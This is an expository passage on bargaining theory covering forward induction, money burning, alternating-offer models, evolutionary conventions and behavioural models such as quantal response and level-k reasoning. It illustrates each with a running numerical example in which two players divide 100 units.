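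- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: deleting a strategy that no rational player would use does not undermine the solution.
- Backward induction: the solution includes an equilibrium in which players also act rationally at points they do not expect to reach.

The second and fourth requirements are enough to settle the example. We can give player 1 an extra strategy, a lottery that takes the outside option with probability 3/4 and otherwise enters and chooses A. This doesn't change the solution, by the second requirement. We can then redescribe the game so that player 1 first either takes the option for certain or moves on to a choice between A, B and the lottery. The lottery is worth 2.25 if player 2 chooses A and 1.5 if player 2 chooses B, whereas B is worth 0 or 1. Player 1 therefore never chooses B, so player 2 chooses A. Backward induction on the new game thus gives the same answer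 as forward induction on the old one.

The requirements do not always lead to a single strategy for each player. If entering could never give player 1 more than 1, player 1 should obviously take the option. Player 2's best response to an irrational entry would then depend on the kind of irrationality, and deleting player 1's bad strategies in different orders would leave player 2 with different replies. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore let a solution be a set of equilibria. None of the three definitions in their paper met all the requirements, but Mertens later found one that did.

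In the battle of the sexes on its own, both (A, A) and (B, B) must count as solutions, because which one is selected depends on which player holds the option. Forward induction can therefore select between two divisions only if something has happened before the players name them.

### What if entering was a mistake?

Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives a different answer because it solves the battle of the sexes in isolation. As in the earlier version of the game, it selects the equilibrium that treats the players alike. With these payoffs, each player chooses their own favourite three-quarters of the time, so the other expects 0.75 from either choice. (Van Damme reverses these weights, but then neither player would be indifferent.) Player 1 takes the outside option because its payoff of 2 exceeds 0.75.

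If player 1 enters anyway, the theory treats this as a mistake, since it models player 1's two decisions as the choices of separate agents, and one agent's action can't signal another's intentions. The division of a dollar therefore depends on when player 1 can take an outside option worth α. The theory gives player 1 a share of √α if the option is an alternative within the bargaining game, but divides the dollar equally if player 1 must decline the option before bargaining begins.

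Standard refinements of equilibrium also allow player 2 to dismiss the entry as what van Damme calls "a sudden stroke of irrationality", after which player 1 returns to the original plan and chooses B. Even Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make mistakes much less often when they lose more by them, permits this. If player 2 is going to choose B, player 1 loses less by entering and choosing B than by entering and choosing A, so entering and choosing B is the more likely mistake.

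If player 1 would choose B after entering by mistake and A after entering on purpose, player 2 should choose B only if the probability of a mistake is above 1/4. If player 1 would follow Harsanyi and Selten's mixture after a mistake, player 2 is indifferent between A and B in that case, so any chance that player 1 entered on purpose makes A the better choice. Forward induction is therefore persuasive advice for player 2. It is riskier advice for player 1, who could gain 1 or lose 2 by entering, and should enter only if at least two-thirds sure that player 2 will choose A.

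### The power to burn money

Now remove the outside option and let player 1 publicly destroy one unit of their own utility before the game. Van Damme proposed examples of this kind in 1989, and Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, independently developed a general theory of them. The elimination goes as follows:

1. Burning and then choosing B gives player 1 at most 1 − 1 = 0. By not burning and choosing A with probability 1/4, player 1 can guarantee 0.75 on average whatever player 2 does. So player 1 never burns and then chooses B.
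2. If player 1 burns, player 2 should therefore expect A and choose A. Burning is now worth 3 − 1 = 2 to player 1.
3. Not burning and choosing B gives at most 1, which is less than 2. So player 1 doesn't do this either.
4. If player 1 does not burn, player 2 should again expect A and choose A.
5. Player 1 now gets 3 without burning and 2 with burning, so player 1 burns nothing.

Having the option to burn is enough to give player 1 their favourite outcome. The argument works for any amount between 0.25 and 2. A smaller amount would not rule out B at step 1, and a larger one would leave player 1 with less than the 1 unit they might get from B.

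In some games, burning no single amount is enough to select the better equilibrium. Suppose each player gets 90 if both choose A, 72 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Player 1 can guarantee 40 on average without burning, so player 1 must burn at least 32 to rule out choosing B afterwards. But burning 32 leaves player 1 with at most 58, which is less than the 72 from B without burning, so B remains possible when player 1 burns nothing. Letting player 1 burn either 33 or 16 solves the problem. Burning 33 signals A and yields 57. Burning 16 and choosing B yields at most 56, so burning 16 also signals A and yields 74. This is more than the 72 from B without burning, so not burning signals A as well.

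Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that if only one player can burn utility, and the available amounts are close enough together, that player gets their favourite outcome without burning anything. The theorem requires that the player strictly prefer this outcome to every other, and that the opponent's part in it be the opponent's only best response. It covers the demand game if each player must demand a whole number of units from 1 to 99. Player 1 then gets 99 of the 100 units, whatever the players' attitudes to risk, if player 1 can burn utility in steps smaller than the difference between their utility from 99 units and from 98.

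The paper's appendix has a similar result for wages. A worker is worth $2 to a firm if highly productive and $1 otherwise, and only the worker knows which. The worker first chooses a level of education, which is useless to the firm but costs productive workers half as much as it costs the others. The worker and the firm then each name a wage at the same time, in steps of ten cents, and the worker gets the wage they asked for if the firm offered at least that much. Forward induction selects wages of $1.90 and $0.90, so the worker gets all but ten cents of their value to the firm. Productive workers get just enough education to stop the others from imitating them, and the option of getting more secures the high wage.

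These results are hard to believe as predictions. Ben-Porath and Dekel cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people don't regard burning money as relevant to the game that follows. The argument also undermines itself, because if everyone accepts that player 1 will get 3 without burning, a player 1 who burns has made a mistake, and player 2 no longer has a clear reason to expect A.

### When both players can burn

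In most negotiations, both sides can make sacrifices, and the advantage goes to whoever can burn money last. If player 1 can burn first and player 2 can burn afterwards, player 2 gets 3, because the elimination argument applies to player 2 whatever player 1 has done.

Van Damme reports that when both players can burn money at the same time, every stable outcome of the battle of the sexes involves some chance of waste. Simultaneous burning can even hurt players who want the same outcome. In one of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, each player can burn 1.5 before playing a stag hunt that pays 9 each at the better equilibrium and 6 each at the safe one. Elimination does not rule out both players burning and then playing safe, which leaves them with 4.5 each. Each may have expected the other to cooperate only if just one of them burned.

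A later sacrifice can also cancel the signal from turning down an outside option. Suppose player 2 can burn one unit after player 1 turns down the 2 units and enters the game. Entering signals that player 1 will choose A if player 2 does not burn. But burning signals that player 2 will choose B, and player 1 should then choose B too. Player 2 would burn, because 3 − 1 = 2 is more than the 1 unit from accepting A. Player 1 would get only 1 by entering, so player 1 takes the outside option.

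Refusing to agree can have the same effect as burning money. Suppose two players play the battle of the sexes twice and expect to choose A both times, which gives player 2 a total of 2. If player 2 instead chooses B in the first round, player 2 gets nothing from it. Choosing A in the second round would then bring player 2's total to only 1, so player 1 should infer that player 2 will choose B again, and should choose B too. Player 2 then gets a total of 3, so the expectation that both players will choose A twice is not stable. By symmetry, neither is the expectation that both will choose B twice.

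### Burning money in alternating offers

When players take turns making offers, the ability to burn money can increase the number of equilibria. *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) studies this effect. Here players threaten to burn money to punish a refusal, whereas under forward induction burning money signals what a player plans to do.

Suppose two risk-neutral players take turns proposing how to divide 100 units, starting with player 1, and each rejection shrinks the total by 10 per cent. Without burning, the only subgame perfect equilibrium gives player 1 52.6 units. Now suppose player 1 can also destroy 20 per cent of what remains whenever player 2 rejects an offer. The old equilibrium survives, because player 1 can choose never to use this power. But there is another equilibrium, in which player 1 asks for 79.5 units and player 2 accepts.

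If player 2 refused, player 1 would burn, and the total would fall to 72 by the next round. Player 2 would then have to offer 51.5 units to player 1 to prevent another rejection, leaving player 2 with 20.5, the same as from accepting at once. The threat is credible because both players expect that if player 1 failed to burn, they would return to the old equilibrium and player 1 would get 42.6 instead of 51.5. Every split between the two equilibria is also possible, so the players again have to coordinate on one.

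Players may carry out the threat. Busch, Shi and Wen, in *Bargaining with surplus destruction*, find equilibria in which the players delay agreement or destroy part of the surplus, although both are fully informed. Delay remains possible even as the time between offers shrinks to zero. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), what the players earn until they settle depends on their choices during the disagreement, such as a union's choice to strike or keep working during wage talks. This model can also have several equilibria, some of them inefficient, if the players are patient enough.

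### Do people reason this way?

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, compared battle-of-the-sexes games with and without an outside option for one player. Without the option, each player chose their own favourite about two-thirds of the time, so mismatches were common. Adding the option changed play, but the experiment found "only limited support" for forward induction. Part of the effect arose because offering the option to just one player made that player's favourite outcome stand out. A player can follow such a cue without asking why the other turned down the option.

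Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, ran a similar test of money burning. Players burned money only about 6 per cent of the time. The theory predicts that nobody will burn, so this low rate doesn't count against it. A control treatment, in which the first player chose between two identical games, is more informative. That choice can't signal anything, yet it helped the first player reach their favourite outcome much as the power to burn did. When participants saw the game as a single table of payoffs instead of a sequence of moves, the first player had no advantage. People seem to have deferred to whoever moved first, which takes much less reasoning than the five steps of the elimination.

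*An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) provides the clearest test of forward induction against Harsanyi and Selten's theory. In 1989 and 1990, 154 students in Bonn played a game in which two players divided 12 points either 9:3 or 6:6 and got nothing if their choices differed. Half the time, at random, player 1 could first take an outside option worth 7 points to player 1 and 4 to player 2. Turning down 7 points makes sense only for a player who hopes to get 9, so forward induction selects 9:3. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects 6:6 in the bargaining game because its Nash product is 36, compared with 27 for 9:3, and so predicts that player 1 will take the 7 points.

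The students almost never reached the 9:3 split after player 1 had turned down the option of 7 points, and the results fitted Harsanyi and Selten's solution much better than forward induction. But the students need not have followed that solution's reasoning. Player 1 had to be at least 78 per cent sure that player 2 would accept 3 points, so doubt was reason enough to take the 7. Balkenborg and Nagel add that doubt alone would not explain why forward induction did well in an earlier experiment with a symmetric battle of the sexes, and they conclude that fairness matters too. Neither outcome stood out in that earlier game, whereas here the equal split was an obvious alternative, and a player 2 who cared about fairness would be reluctant to accept 3 points.

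## Where independent methods agree on the Nash split and where they do not

Zeuthen's rule, risk dominance and Nash's smoothing all lead to the Nash split in the running example, provided the players are alike in certain respects. Two very different methods also reach it, one in which the players take turns making offers and one in which large populations gradually settle on a custom without anyone reasoning about an opponent. But each method has close variants that lead to other splits, which weakens the evidence that agreement between independent methods would otherwise provide for the Nash split.

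### Taking turns

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-proposal in the next round. There is no limit on the number of rounds. Both players are impatient, so anything they receive one round later is worth only δ times as much to them, where δ is between 0 and 1. Nash equilibrium allows every division, because each player could plan to hold out for a particular share whatever happens. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes plans that a player wouldn't want to carry out when the time came, which leaves only one division.

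Binmore and colleagues present a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Here is the version for two equally patient, risk-neutral players who divide a total of 1:

1. Let m be the least that a proposer can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium, and M the most.
2. A player who refuses becomes the next proposer, which is worth at most δM today. They will therefore accept any offer above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM.
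3. By refusing, the same player can secure at least δm, so M is at most 1 − δm.
4. Combining the two inequalities shows that m is at least 1/(1 + δ) and M is at most 1/(1 + δ). Since m can't exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, player 1 asks for 0.526 and player 2 accepts the remaining 0.474 at once. If δ is 0.99, player 1 gets 0.503. The advantage of going first therefore disappears as the loss from each round of delay approaches zero.

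In 1986, Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky reinterpreted the model. In their version, the players don't mind waiting, but after each refusal there is a probability p that the talks end for good. The same proof works with 1 − p in place of δ, and the utilities now represent attitudes to risk. In the running example, player 1 gets the following shares.

| Chance of breakdown after a refusal | Player 1's share if player 1 proposes | Player 1's share if player 2 proposes |
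|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.7 | 42.9 |
| 10% | 70.1 | 63.1 |
| 1% | 67.0 | 66.3 |

Both columns approach the Nash split. Each player's gain from the other's proposal is 1 − p times their gain from their own. Moving from player 1's proposal to player 2's therefore multiplies player 1's gain by 1 − p and divides player 2's gain by 1 − p, so both proposals have the same Nash product. With a 10 per cent risk, for example, both products are 383.3. The Nash product has a single peak, at the Nash split, and the two proposals approach it from either side as p shrinks.

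### Other costs of holding out

The split depends on whether the players settle to avoid risk or delay. If they settle only to avoid delay, they never face a gamble, so their attitudes to risk are irrelevant. Suppose both value 100 units in the next round the same as 90 now. As the rounds become shorter, their agreement approaches an equal split, even though player 2 is risk-averse. The result still has the form of a Nash solution, but the utilities in the formula have to represent preferences about time.

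Unequal patience leads to a generalized Nash solution, in which each player's weight is inversely proportional to their discount rate. A risk-neutral player who discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets a third of the total. The difference in patience matters less when the talks may break down, because each player's weight is then 1 divided by the sum of the breakdown rate and their discount rate. With discount rates of 10 and 5 per cent a year, the weights are in the ratio 1:2 if breakdown is impossible, but 1:1.09 if it occurs at a rate of 50 per cent a year.

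A fixed cost per round has a much larger effect. Suppose two risk-neutral players divide 100 units, and each round of delay costs player 1 one unit and player 2 two units. Player 1 then gets all 100. With the costs reversed, player 1 gets only one unit, despite going first. Under discounting, a player with a large share loses more from delay than a player with a small one, which limits how far the split can move. A fixed cost doesn't grow with the share, so the player with the lower cost can keep demanding more. If the costs are equal and small, many equilibria exist, and in some of them the players refuse offers before they agree.

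The model also treats outside options differently from Harsanyi and Selten's theory. Suppose two very patient, risk-neutral players divide a dollar, and player 1 can leave for 36 cents after refusing an offer. In the model, player 1 still gets 50 cents, because player 2 knows that leaving would be worse for player 1 than continuing to bargain. If the option is worth 64 cents, player 1 gets 64 cents. Harsanyi and Selten's solution gives player 1 a share of 60 cents in the first case and 80 cents in the second. Binmore and colleagues find the disagreement "worrying", though they note that the two games are not strictly comparable.

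Small changes in the rules matter here too. If a player can leave as soon as the other refuses their offer, as when someone makes a final offer by telephone and hangs up, there are several equilibria, and the other player believes the threat to leave in only some of them.

### Whole units and a third player

Rubinstein's result requires that players can make very small concessions. If they must divide 100 units in whole numbers and the discount factor δ is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium outcome. Suppose both expect an 80:20 split and player 2 offers only 79. Player 1 can refuse and expect 80 in the next round, which is worth more than 79.2 today. Giving up even one unit is worse for either player than waiting a round, so neither has a reason to concede.

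Binmore and colleagues think that units of money are usually small enough not to affect the result. But the argument for the Nash split relies on δ approaching 1, and for any fixed unit of money, a high enough δ makes all the other divisions equilibria again. The method therefore selects the Nash split only if the smallest unit shrinks faster than the loss from delaying agreement by one round.

With three players, the result fails even if the good is perfectly divisible. In Shaked's example, the players take turns proposing, and both of the others must accept. If δ is at least 1/2, every division is an equilibrium. Suppose the players are dividing 100 units and expect player 1 to get 10 and the others 45 each. If player 1 asks for 40, at least one of the others must receive less than 50. Everyone then expects that player to get all 100 units in the next round, so the player refuses, and player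 1 gains nothing by asking for more.

One can avoid this by requiring stationary strategies, in which players ignore the history of the talks. If δ is 0.9, the players then get 36.9, 33.2 and 29.9 units, in the order they propose, and these shares become equal as δ approaches 1. But Binmore and colleagues doubt that the requirement is reasonable, because under it a player who has demanded 60 units in every previous round must still expect the other to believe that the next demand will be 50.

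### Customs that are hard to upset

In 1993, Peyton Young proposed a model in which people follow precedent. Agastya's *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (1994) restates and extends it. In each period, one person from each of two large populations, such as landowners and tenants, plays the demand game. Each looks at a random sample of the other side's recent demands and makes the demand that would have done best against it. If the samples cover less than half of the recent record, play settles into a convention in which everyone expects the same split. Any efficient split that gives both sides something can become a convention.

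People also make occasional mistakes, and enough mistakes in a short time can replace one convention with another. As mistakes become rarer, the populations spend nearly all their time at the convention that takes the most mistakes to upset. Young called such a convention stochastically stable.

Suppose the convention in the running example is 67:33, but a few people on player 1's side ask for 68. Someone on player 2's side can keep demanding 33 and sometimes get nothing, or demand 32 and always succeed. Demanding 32 lowers their utility from √33 to √32, a loss of 1.53 per cent, so they do it if more than 1.53 per cent of the demands in their sample are for 68. The table shows the corresponding figures for several conventions.

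| Convention | Mistakes needed before player 1's side gives up a unit | Mistakes needed before player 2's side gives up a unit | Easier of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 2.00% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| 62:38 | 1.61% | 1.32% | 1.32% |
| 67:33 | 1.49% | 1.53% | 1.49% |
| 80:20 | 1.25% | 2.53% | 1.25% |

The hardest convention to upset is 67:33, the whole-unit division closest to the Nash split. Mistakenly asking for too little has less effect than asking for too much. Even when people on player 1's side ask for almost nothing, player 2's side raises its demand only if these mistakes make up more than half of the sample. Having a smallest unit also distorts the result less here than in alternating offers, since it only rounds the answer.

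The result depends on both sides having samples of the same size. A few mistakes are less likely to sway people who look at more past games, so the better-informed side does better. If player 1's side takes samples twice as large, it gets 80 units in the long run, while samples half as large give it 50. Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, allow some people to respond to the other side's likely response instead of its past demands. This sometimes helps them, but the Nash split remains the long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed.

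Agastya changes what happens to unclaimed units. If player 1's side also receives half of the remainder when demands total less than 100, its long-run share in the running example falls from 66.7 to 50, even though the change seems to favor it. People on that side have less reason to resist when the other side asks for too much, because they will recover half of any unit they give up.

### When the mistakes take another form

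Young showed in 1998 that the same kind of process leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the unanimity game, which evolutionary theorists usually call the contract game. In *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003) compare two learning dynamics and derive a different stability condition for each. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) report in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* that when mistakes are equally likely in every direction, Binmore, Samuelson and Young's analysis selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky split in the unanimity game and the Nash split in the demand game.

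In the unanimity game, a person who gives up a unit no longer agrees with anyone who still follows the convention, so giving in is worthwhile only if slightly more than half of the other side asks for an extra unit. A mistaken offer of everything is much more tempting, so fewer people need to make it. At the Nash split, player 2's side switches if 36.6 per cent of player 1's side offers it all 100 units. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, 38.2 per cent of either side must make such an offer to upset the convention. This is the highest threshold for any split, because the threshold depends on what people get now as a fraction of the most they could get, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes this fraction equal for both sides.

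The evolutionary result conflicts seriously with risk dominance, which selects the Nash split in both games. If only two splits were possible, the evolutionary process would also select the one with the larger Nash product. The results differ because people can jump to extreme divisions that a comparison of two splits leaves out.

Naidu and colleagues object that people rarely make such generous mistakes. Someone who departs from a custom, such as an employer who locks out demanding workers, usually hopes to gain by it. If mistakes are intentional, meaning that people make only those that would benefit them if everyone else went along, the unanimity game again selects the Nash split. In one of their examples, the three possible contracts pay (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1). Random mistakes select (12, 20), which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because each side gets the same fraction, a third,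 of its best payoff. Intentional mistakes select (5, 60), which has the largest Nash product.

Intentional mistakes also favour the smaller population, because its proportion of mistakes is more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. In the running example of the demand game, player 1's side receives 80 in the long run, instead of 66.7, if it has half as many members as player 2's.

People may also make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it. The logit choice rule is a standard model of this, in which the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the utility lost. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues) applies the rule to the unanimity game, and *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) applies it to the demand game. The next table applies their formulas to the running example. Where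 there are two figures, the first uses the players' original utilities, with maximums of 100 and 10, and the second rescales both maximums to 1.

| Mistakes people make | Player 1's share in the demand game | Player 1's share in the unanimity game |
|---|---|---|
| Any, all equally likely | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Only in their own favour, all equally likely | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Any, but costly ones are rarer | 66.7 | 56.2 or 61.8 |
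| Only in their own favour, and costly ones are rarer | 33.1 or 64.7 | 9.5 or 61.8 |

The bottom right entry is the egalitarian solution, which gives both players the same utility. In the unanimity game, about half of a population must ask for more to upset any convention, so a convention's stability depends on how often people do so. Asking for more puts their current payoff at risk, so the worse-off side does it more often, and the most stable convention gives that side as much as possible. In the demand game, the same kind of mistake leads to a compromise between the egalitarian and Nash solutions.

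Rescaling a player's utilities changes these answers, although it doesn't change that player's preferences. Hwang and colleagues explain that the logit rule gives the scale a meaning because it translates a loss of utility into a probability, and we can compare probabilities between people. This is coherent, but the theory can't select a split until we measure how much each side's probability of making a mistake depends on the utility it would lose.

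Hwang and colleagues also studied the mistakes people make. In Hong Kong, 100 participants played a unanimity game for up to 200 rounds in groups of ten against ten, without knowing the other side's payoffs. More than 90 per cent of their choices were best responses. Of the 1,012 that weren't, 844 were in the participant's own favour, and mistakes were more common when the best response paid less. These patterns support the assumptions in the last row of the table, so they consider the egalitarian solution the most likely long-run norm. But three of the five sessions settled on the Nash split, one on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and one on the egalitarian split. The long-run prediction is an extrapolation, since no experiment could last long enough for one convention to replace another many times.

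### Axioms that lead elsewhere

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are not fully rational. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible object to one of two people with equal claims. Under both solutions, the arbitrator should toss a coin. But an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its results, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two results.

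Peitler turns this into two axioms. If a rule selects an outcome when lotteries are impossible, it must still select that outcome when they become possible. If it selects two outcomes when lotteries are possible, it must also select every lottery between them. Together with efficiency, scale invariance and weaker versions of Nash's other two axioms, these lead to relative utilitarianism, which rescales each player's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and their best outcome 1, and then maximizes the sum.

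In the running example, the sum is x/100 + √(100 − x)/10. It is 1.207 at an equal split, 1.236 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and 1.244 at the Nash split, and it peaks at 1.25 when player 1 gets 75 units. Relative utilitarianism therefore gives the risk-averse player even less than Nash's rule does.

The usual objection is that a coin toss treats people fairly. Peitler replies that its appeal comes from considerations we should set aside, such as fear of a biased arbitrator or the satisfaction of having had a chance. That may be right for an arbitrator, who makes one decision on behalf of the group, but it is less clear why an agreement between two bargainers should satisfy these axioms, since their interests are opposed and they have no common preference to maximize. The rule also fails to select a split in the simplest bargaining problem, where two risk-neutral players divide 100 units,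 because every efficient split has the same sum, 1.

Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, allow a rule to select several outcomes because no common standard ranks them. Suppose a rule selects both an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total. If a new equal outcome becomes available that is better for everyone than the old equal one, it should replace the old one, but the unequal outcome may remain. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, extended to such rules, forbids this, so Nakada and Nakamura weaken it.

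The resulting solutions always include the outcomes of some generalized Nash solution, but they may include many others. One such solution rejects a split only if another has a larger weighted Nash product for every weight in some range. If player 1's weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, this rule accepts every split that gives player 1 between 57.1 and 75 units. The rule reasonably describes which splits an arbitrator could defend without knowing the parties' exact bargaining power, but two players who have to name compatible demands would still need another way to choose among them.

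### A common assumption about risk

The table compares the main methods on the running example. For methods that rely on a small risk, cost or error, it lists the share they approach as that quantity shrinks to zero.

| Method | Main assumption | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| Zeuthen's rule | The player with the smaller risk limit concedes | 66.7 |
| Risk dominance | All degrees of confidence are equally likely | 66.7 |
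| Nash's smoothing | Both players face the same risk that their demands won't fit | 66.7 |
| Alternating offers with risk | Both face the same risk of breakdown | 66.7 |
| Alternating offers with delay | Both discount units at the same rate | 50 |
| Evolution, demand game | Both sides have equally large samples, and all mistakes are equally likely | 66.7 |
| Evolution, unanimity game | All mistakes are equally likely | 61.8 |
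| Forward induction | Only player 1 can burn money, and demands are in whole units | 99 |
| Relative utilitarianism | The outcome must suit a single rational arbitrator | 75 |

Most of the methods that select the Nash split rely on the same reasoning as Nash's smoothing. A player who holds out for more risks losing their whole gain, and the same risk deters both players equally only at the Nash split. The risk in alternating offers is that the talks will end, and in Young's model it is that a player will meet someone who demands too much.

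So the methods agree largely because they share two assumptions, that losses are proportional to gains and that the players are equally exposed to those losses. If the players are unequally exposed, because they differ in patience, sample size or uncertainty about each other's demands, the result is usually a generalized Nash solution. If losses aren't proportional to gains, the Nash formula can fail, as it does when each round has a fixed cost.

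Even these assumptions do not quite guarantee the Nash split. In the model in Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be. Toughness brings a larger share but makes breakdown more likely, and the player with more to lose has less reason to be tough. Two players with the same utility function split the total equally. In Rasmusen's main example, each player's share is their toughness divided by the total toughness. With this formula, player 1 in the running example gets 58.6 units, however small the risk of breakdown becomes. The player with the larger share gains fewer extra units from the same increase in toughness, whereas the Nash split requires both players to gain the same number of units for the same risk.

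The agreement is also less impressive because of how theorists search for models. Binmore and colleagues describe a research programme, dating back to Nash, that tests a proposed solution by looking for a realistic game that leads to it. Such games exist for rival solutions too. In one by Hervé Moulin, the players bid for the right to make the first proposal. Each bid is a probability, and a player who rejects the winner's proposal can name their own terms and get them with the probability the winner bid. In the running example, both bid 0.618, which leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. Peitler constructs a game in which the relative utilitarian outcome is an equilibrium.

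Such a game is therefore weak evidence for a solution unless it resembles the negotiation in question. The case for the Nash split is strongest when an outside event, such as another buyer's bid, would end the talks for both sides at once, because both then face the same risk. There is no similar reason to expect two parties to be equally patient or equally well informed. If they don't know how differences in patience or information affect their bargaining weights, agreeing on the generalized Nash formula won't help them choose a split, since every efficient split is the solution for some pair of weights.

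## Predicting which split people choose: quantal response and level-k models

Even with a theory of rational play to recommend a demand, a bargainer needs to know what the other person will actually ask for. In the running example, player 1 should demand 66.7 according to risk dominance, but will earn nothing if player 2 asks for half.

Behavioural game theory has two main models for predicting how much people demand in bargaining. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct expectations about each other but make mistakes when they choose. In a level-k model, players choose the best response to their expectations, but those expectations are often wrong.

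### Why noisy players ask for less

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its most common version, the logit version, a player makes each possible demand with this probability:

probability of demanding x = exp(expected utility of x ÷ μ) ÷ (sum of exp(expected utility ÷ μ) over all possible demands)

The error parameter μ measures how noisy the player's choices are. If μ is very large, all demands are almost equally likely. As μ approaches zero, the player almost always makes the best demand. In the demand game, the expected utility of demanding x is the utility of getting x multiplied by the probability that the other player leaves at least x. In equilibrium, this probability must match the one the formula gives for the other player's demands.

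Suppose two risk-neutral players can each demand 40, 50 or 60 of 100 units, and μ is 10 for both. In the logit equilibrium where they behave alike, the numbers are:

| Demand | Chance of success | Expected utility | Probability of making this demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40.0 | 29% |
| 50 | 97% | 48.5 | 68% |
| 60 | 29% | 17.5 | 3% |

The best demand is 50. Asking for 40 instead lowers a player's average payoff by 8.5 units, while asking for 60 lowers it by 31, so players ask for 40 about ten times as often as 60. Asking for slightly too much is worse because it usually leaves the player with nothing, whereas a player who asks for slightly too little loses only the difference.

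*The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (Čabelka, 2000) studies players who can demand any share. The next table shows its results for two equally noisy, risk-neutral players, with amounts converted to a total of 100 units.

| Error parameter μ | Average demand | Middle 80% of demands | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.9 | 11.2 to 88.7 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 43.1 | 26.4 to 57.3 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 45.1 | 38.3 to 49.9 | 43.6 |

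Players with μ = 100 choose almost at random, so they show no caution. At μ = 10 they can tell that high demands are dangerous, and they ask for much less than half. At μ = 5 they can predict each other better, so they need a smaller safety margin. When a player with μ = 5 meets one with μ = 100, the first player's average payoff falls from 43.6 to 24.0, because no demand is safe against someone who chooses almost at random. The second player's payoff falls only from 17.0 to 15.3.

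### Does the noise lead to the Nash split?

Čabelka proved that a logit equilibrium always exists in the demand game, and that there is only one if the players are noisy enough. For two risk-neutral players dividing 100 units, the noise parameter μ must be above about 384 for both. That is far too noisy to be realistic, since estimates from experiments on two other games put μ at roughly a tenth of the range of possible payoffs, which would be about 10 here. No second equilibrium appeared in the computations at lower values of μ, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

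Čabelka computed two examples with a risk-averse player 1 and a risk-neutral player 2 to find which split the players approach as the noise shrinks. Both players had the same error parameter, the smallest the software could handle.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Nash split | 30:70 | 40:60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky split | 32.8:67.2 | 42.2:57.8 |
| Most likely demands | 30.6 and 68.5 | 40.0 and 59.1 |
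| Median demands | 28.9 and 66.7 | 39.3 and 56.2 |

These results suggest that the demands converge to the Nash split, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in *The Nash Demand Game Revisited*. The paper gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky splits as about 23:77 and 13:87, far from the computed demands, but those are the splits that give both players the same utility. The correct Kalai–Smorodinsky splits, shown in the table, are within three units of the Nash splits. Player 1's most likely demand is clearly closer to the Nash split in both examples, but in the first example player 2's most likely demand is about midway between the two solutions.

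Čabelka conjectures that convergence to the Nash split holds in general when both error parameters fall to zero at the same rate. If this is true for all utility functions, it must also be true when one player stays ten times as noisy as the other. Multiplying a player's utilities by ten has the same effect on the formula as dividing their error parameter by ten, and it doesn't change the Nash split. That would be surprising, because in the models of strategic uncertainty the less uncertain player gets more.

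It is also unclear what the noise represents. In a simple laboratory game, people are unlikely to make large calculation errors or change their preferences from one minute to the next. As Čabelka points out, a group's choices can fit the logit formula even if no individual follows it. For example, some people may always be cautious and others always greedy.

### Limited steps of reasoning

A level-k model starts with a level-0 player, who does not reason about the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In many versions, level-0 players exist only as level-1 players' beliefs about their opponents.

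Suppose a level-0 player in the running example is equally likely to demand any amount from 0 to 100.

1. At level 1, a demand of x succeeds with probability (100 − x)/100. Player 1 maximizes x(100 − x) and demands 50. Player 2 has square-root utility, so they maximize √x × (100 − x) and demand 33.3.
2. At level 2, player 1 expects player 2 to demand 33.3 and so demands 66.7. Player 2 expects player 1 to demand 50 and so demands 50.
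3. At level 3, player 1 expects a demand of 50 and player 2 expects a demand of 66.7. They therefore demand 50 and 33.3, just as they did at level 1, and the demands keep alternating from there.

| | Player 2 at level 1 demands 33.3 | Player 2 at level 2 demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at level 1 demands 50 | 16.7 wasted | equal split |
| Player 1 at level 2 demands 66.7 | Nash split | breakdown |

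If half the players on each side are at level 1 and half are at level 2, each of these outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. Two level-2 players reason further than two level-1 players but lose all 100 units instead of 16.7.

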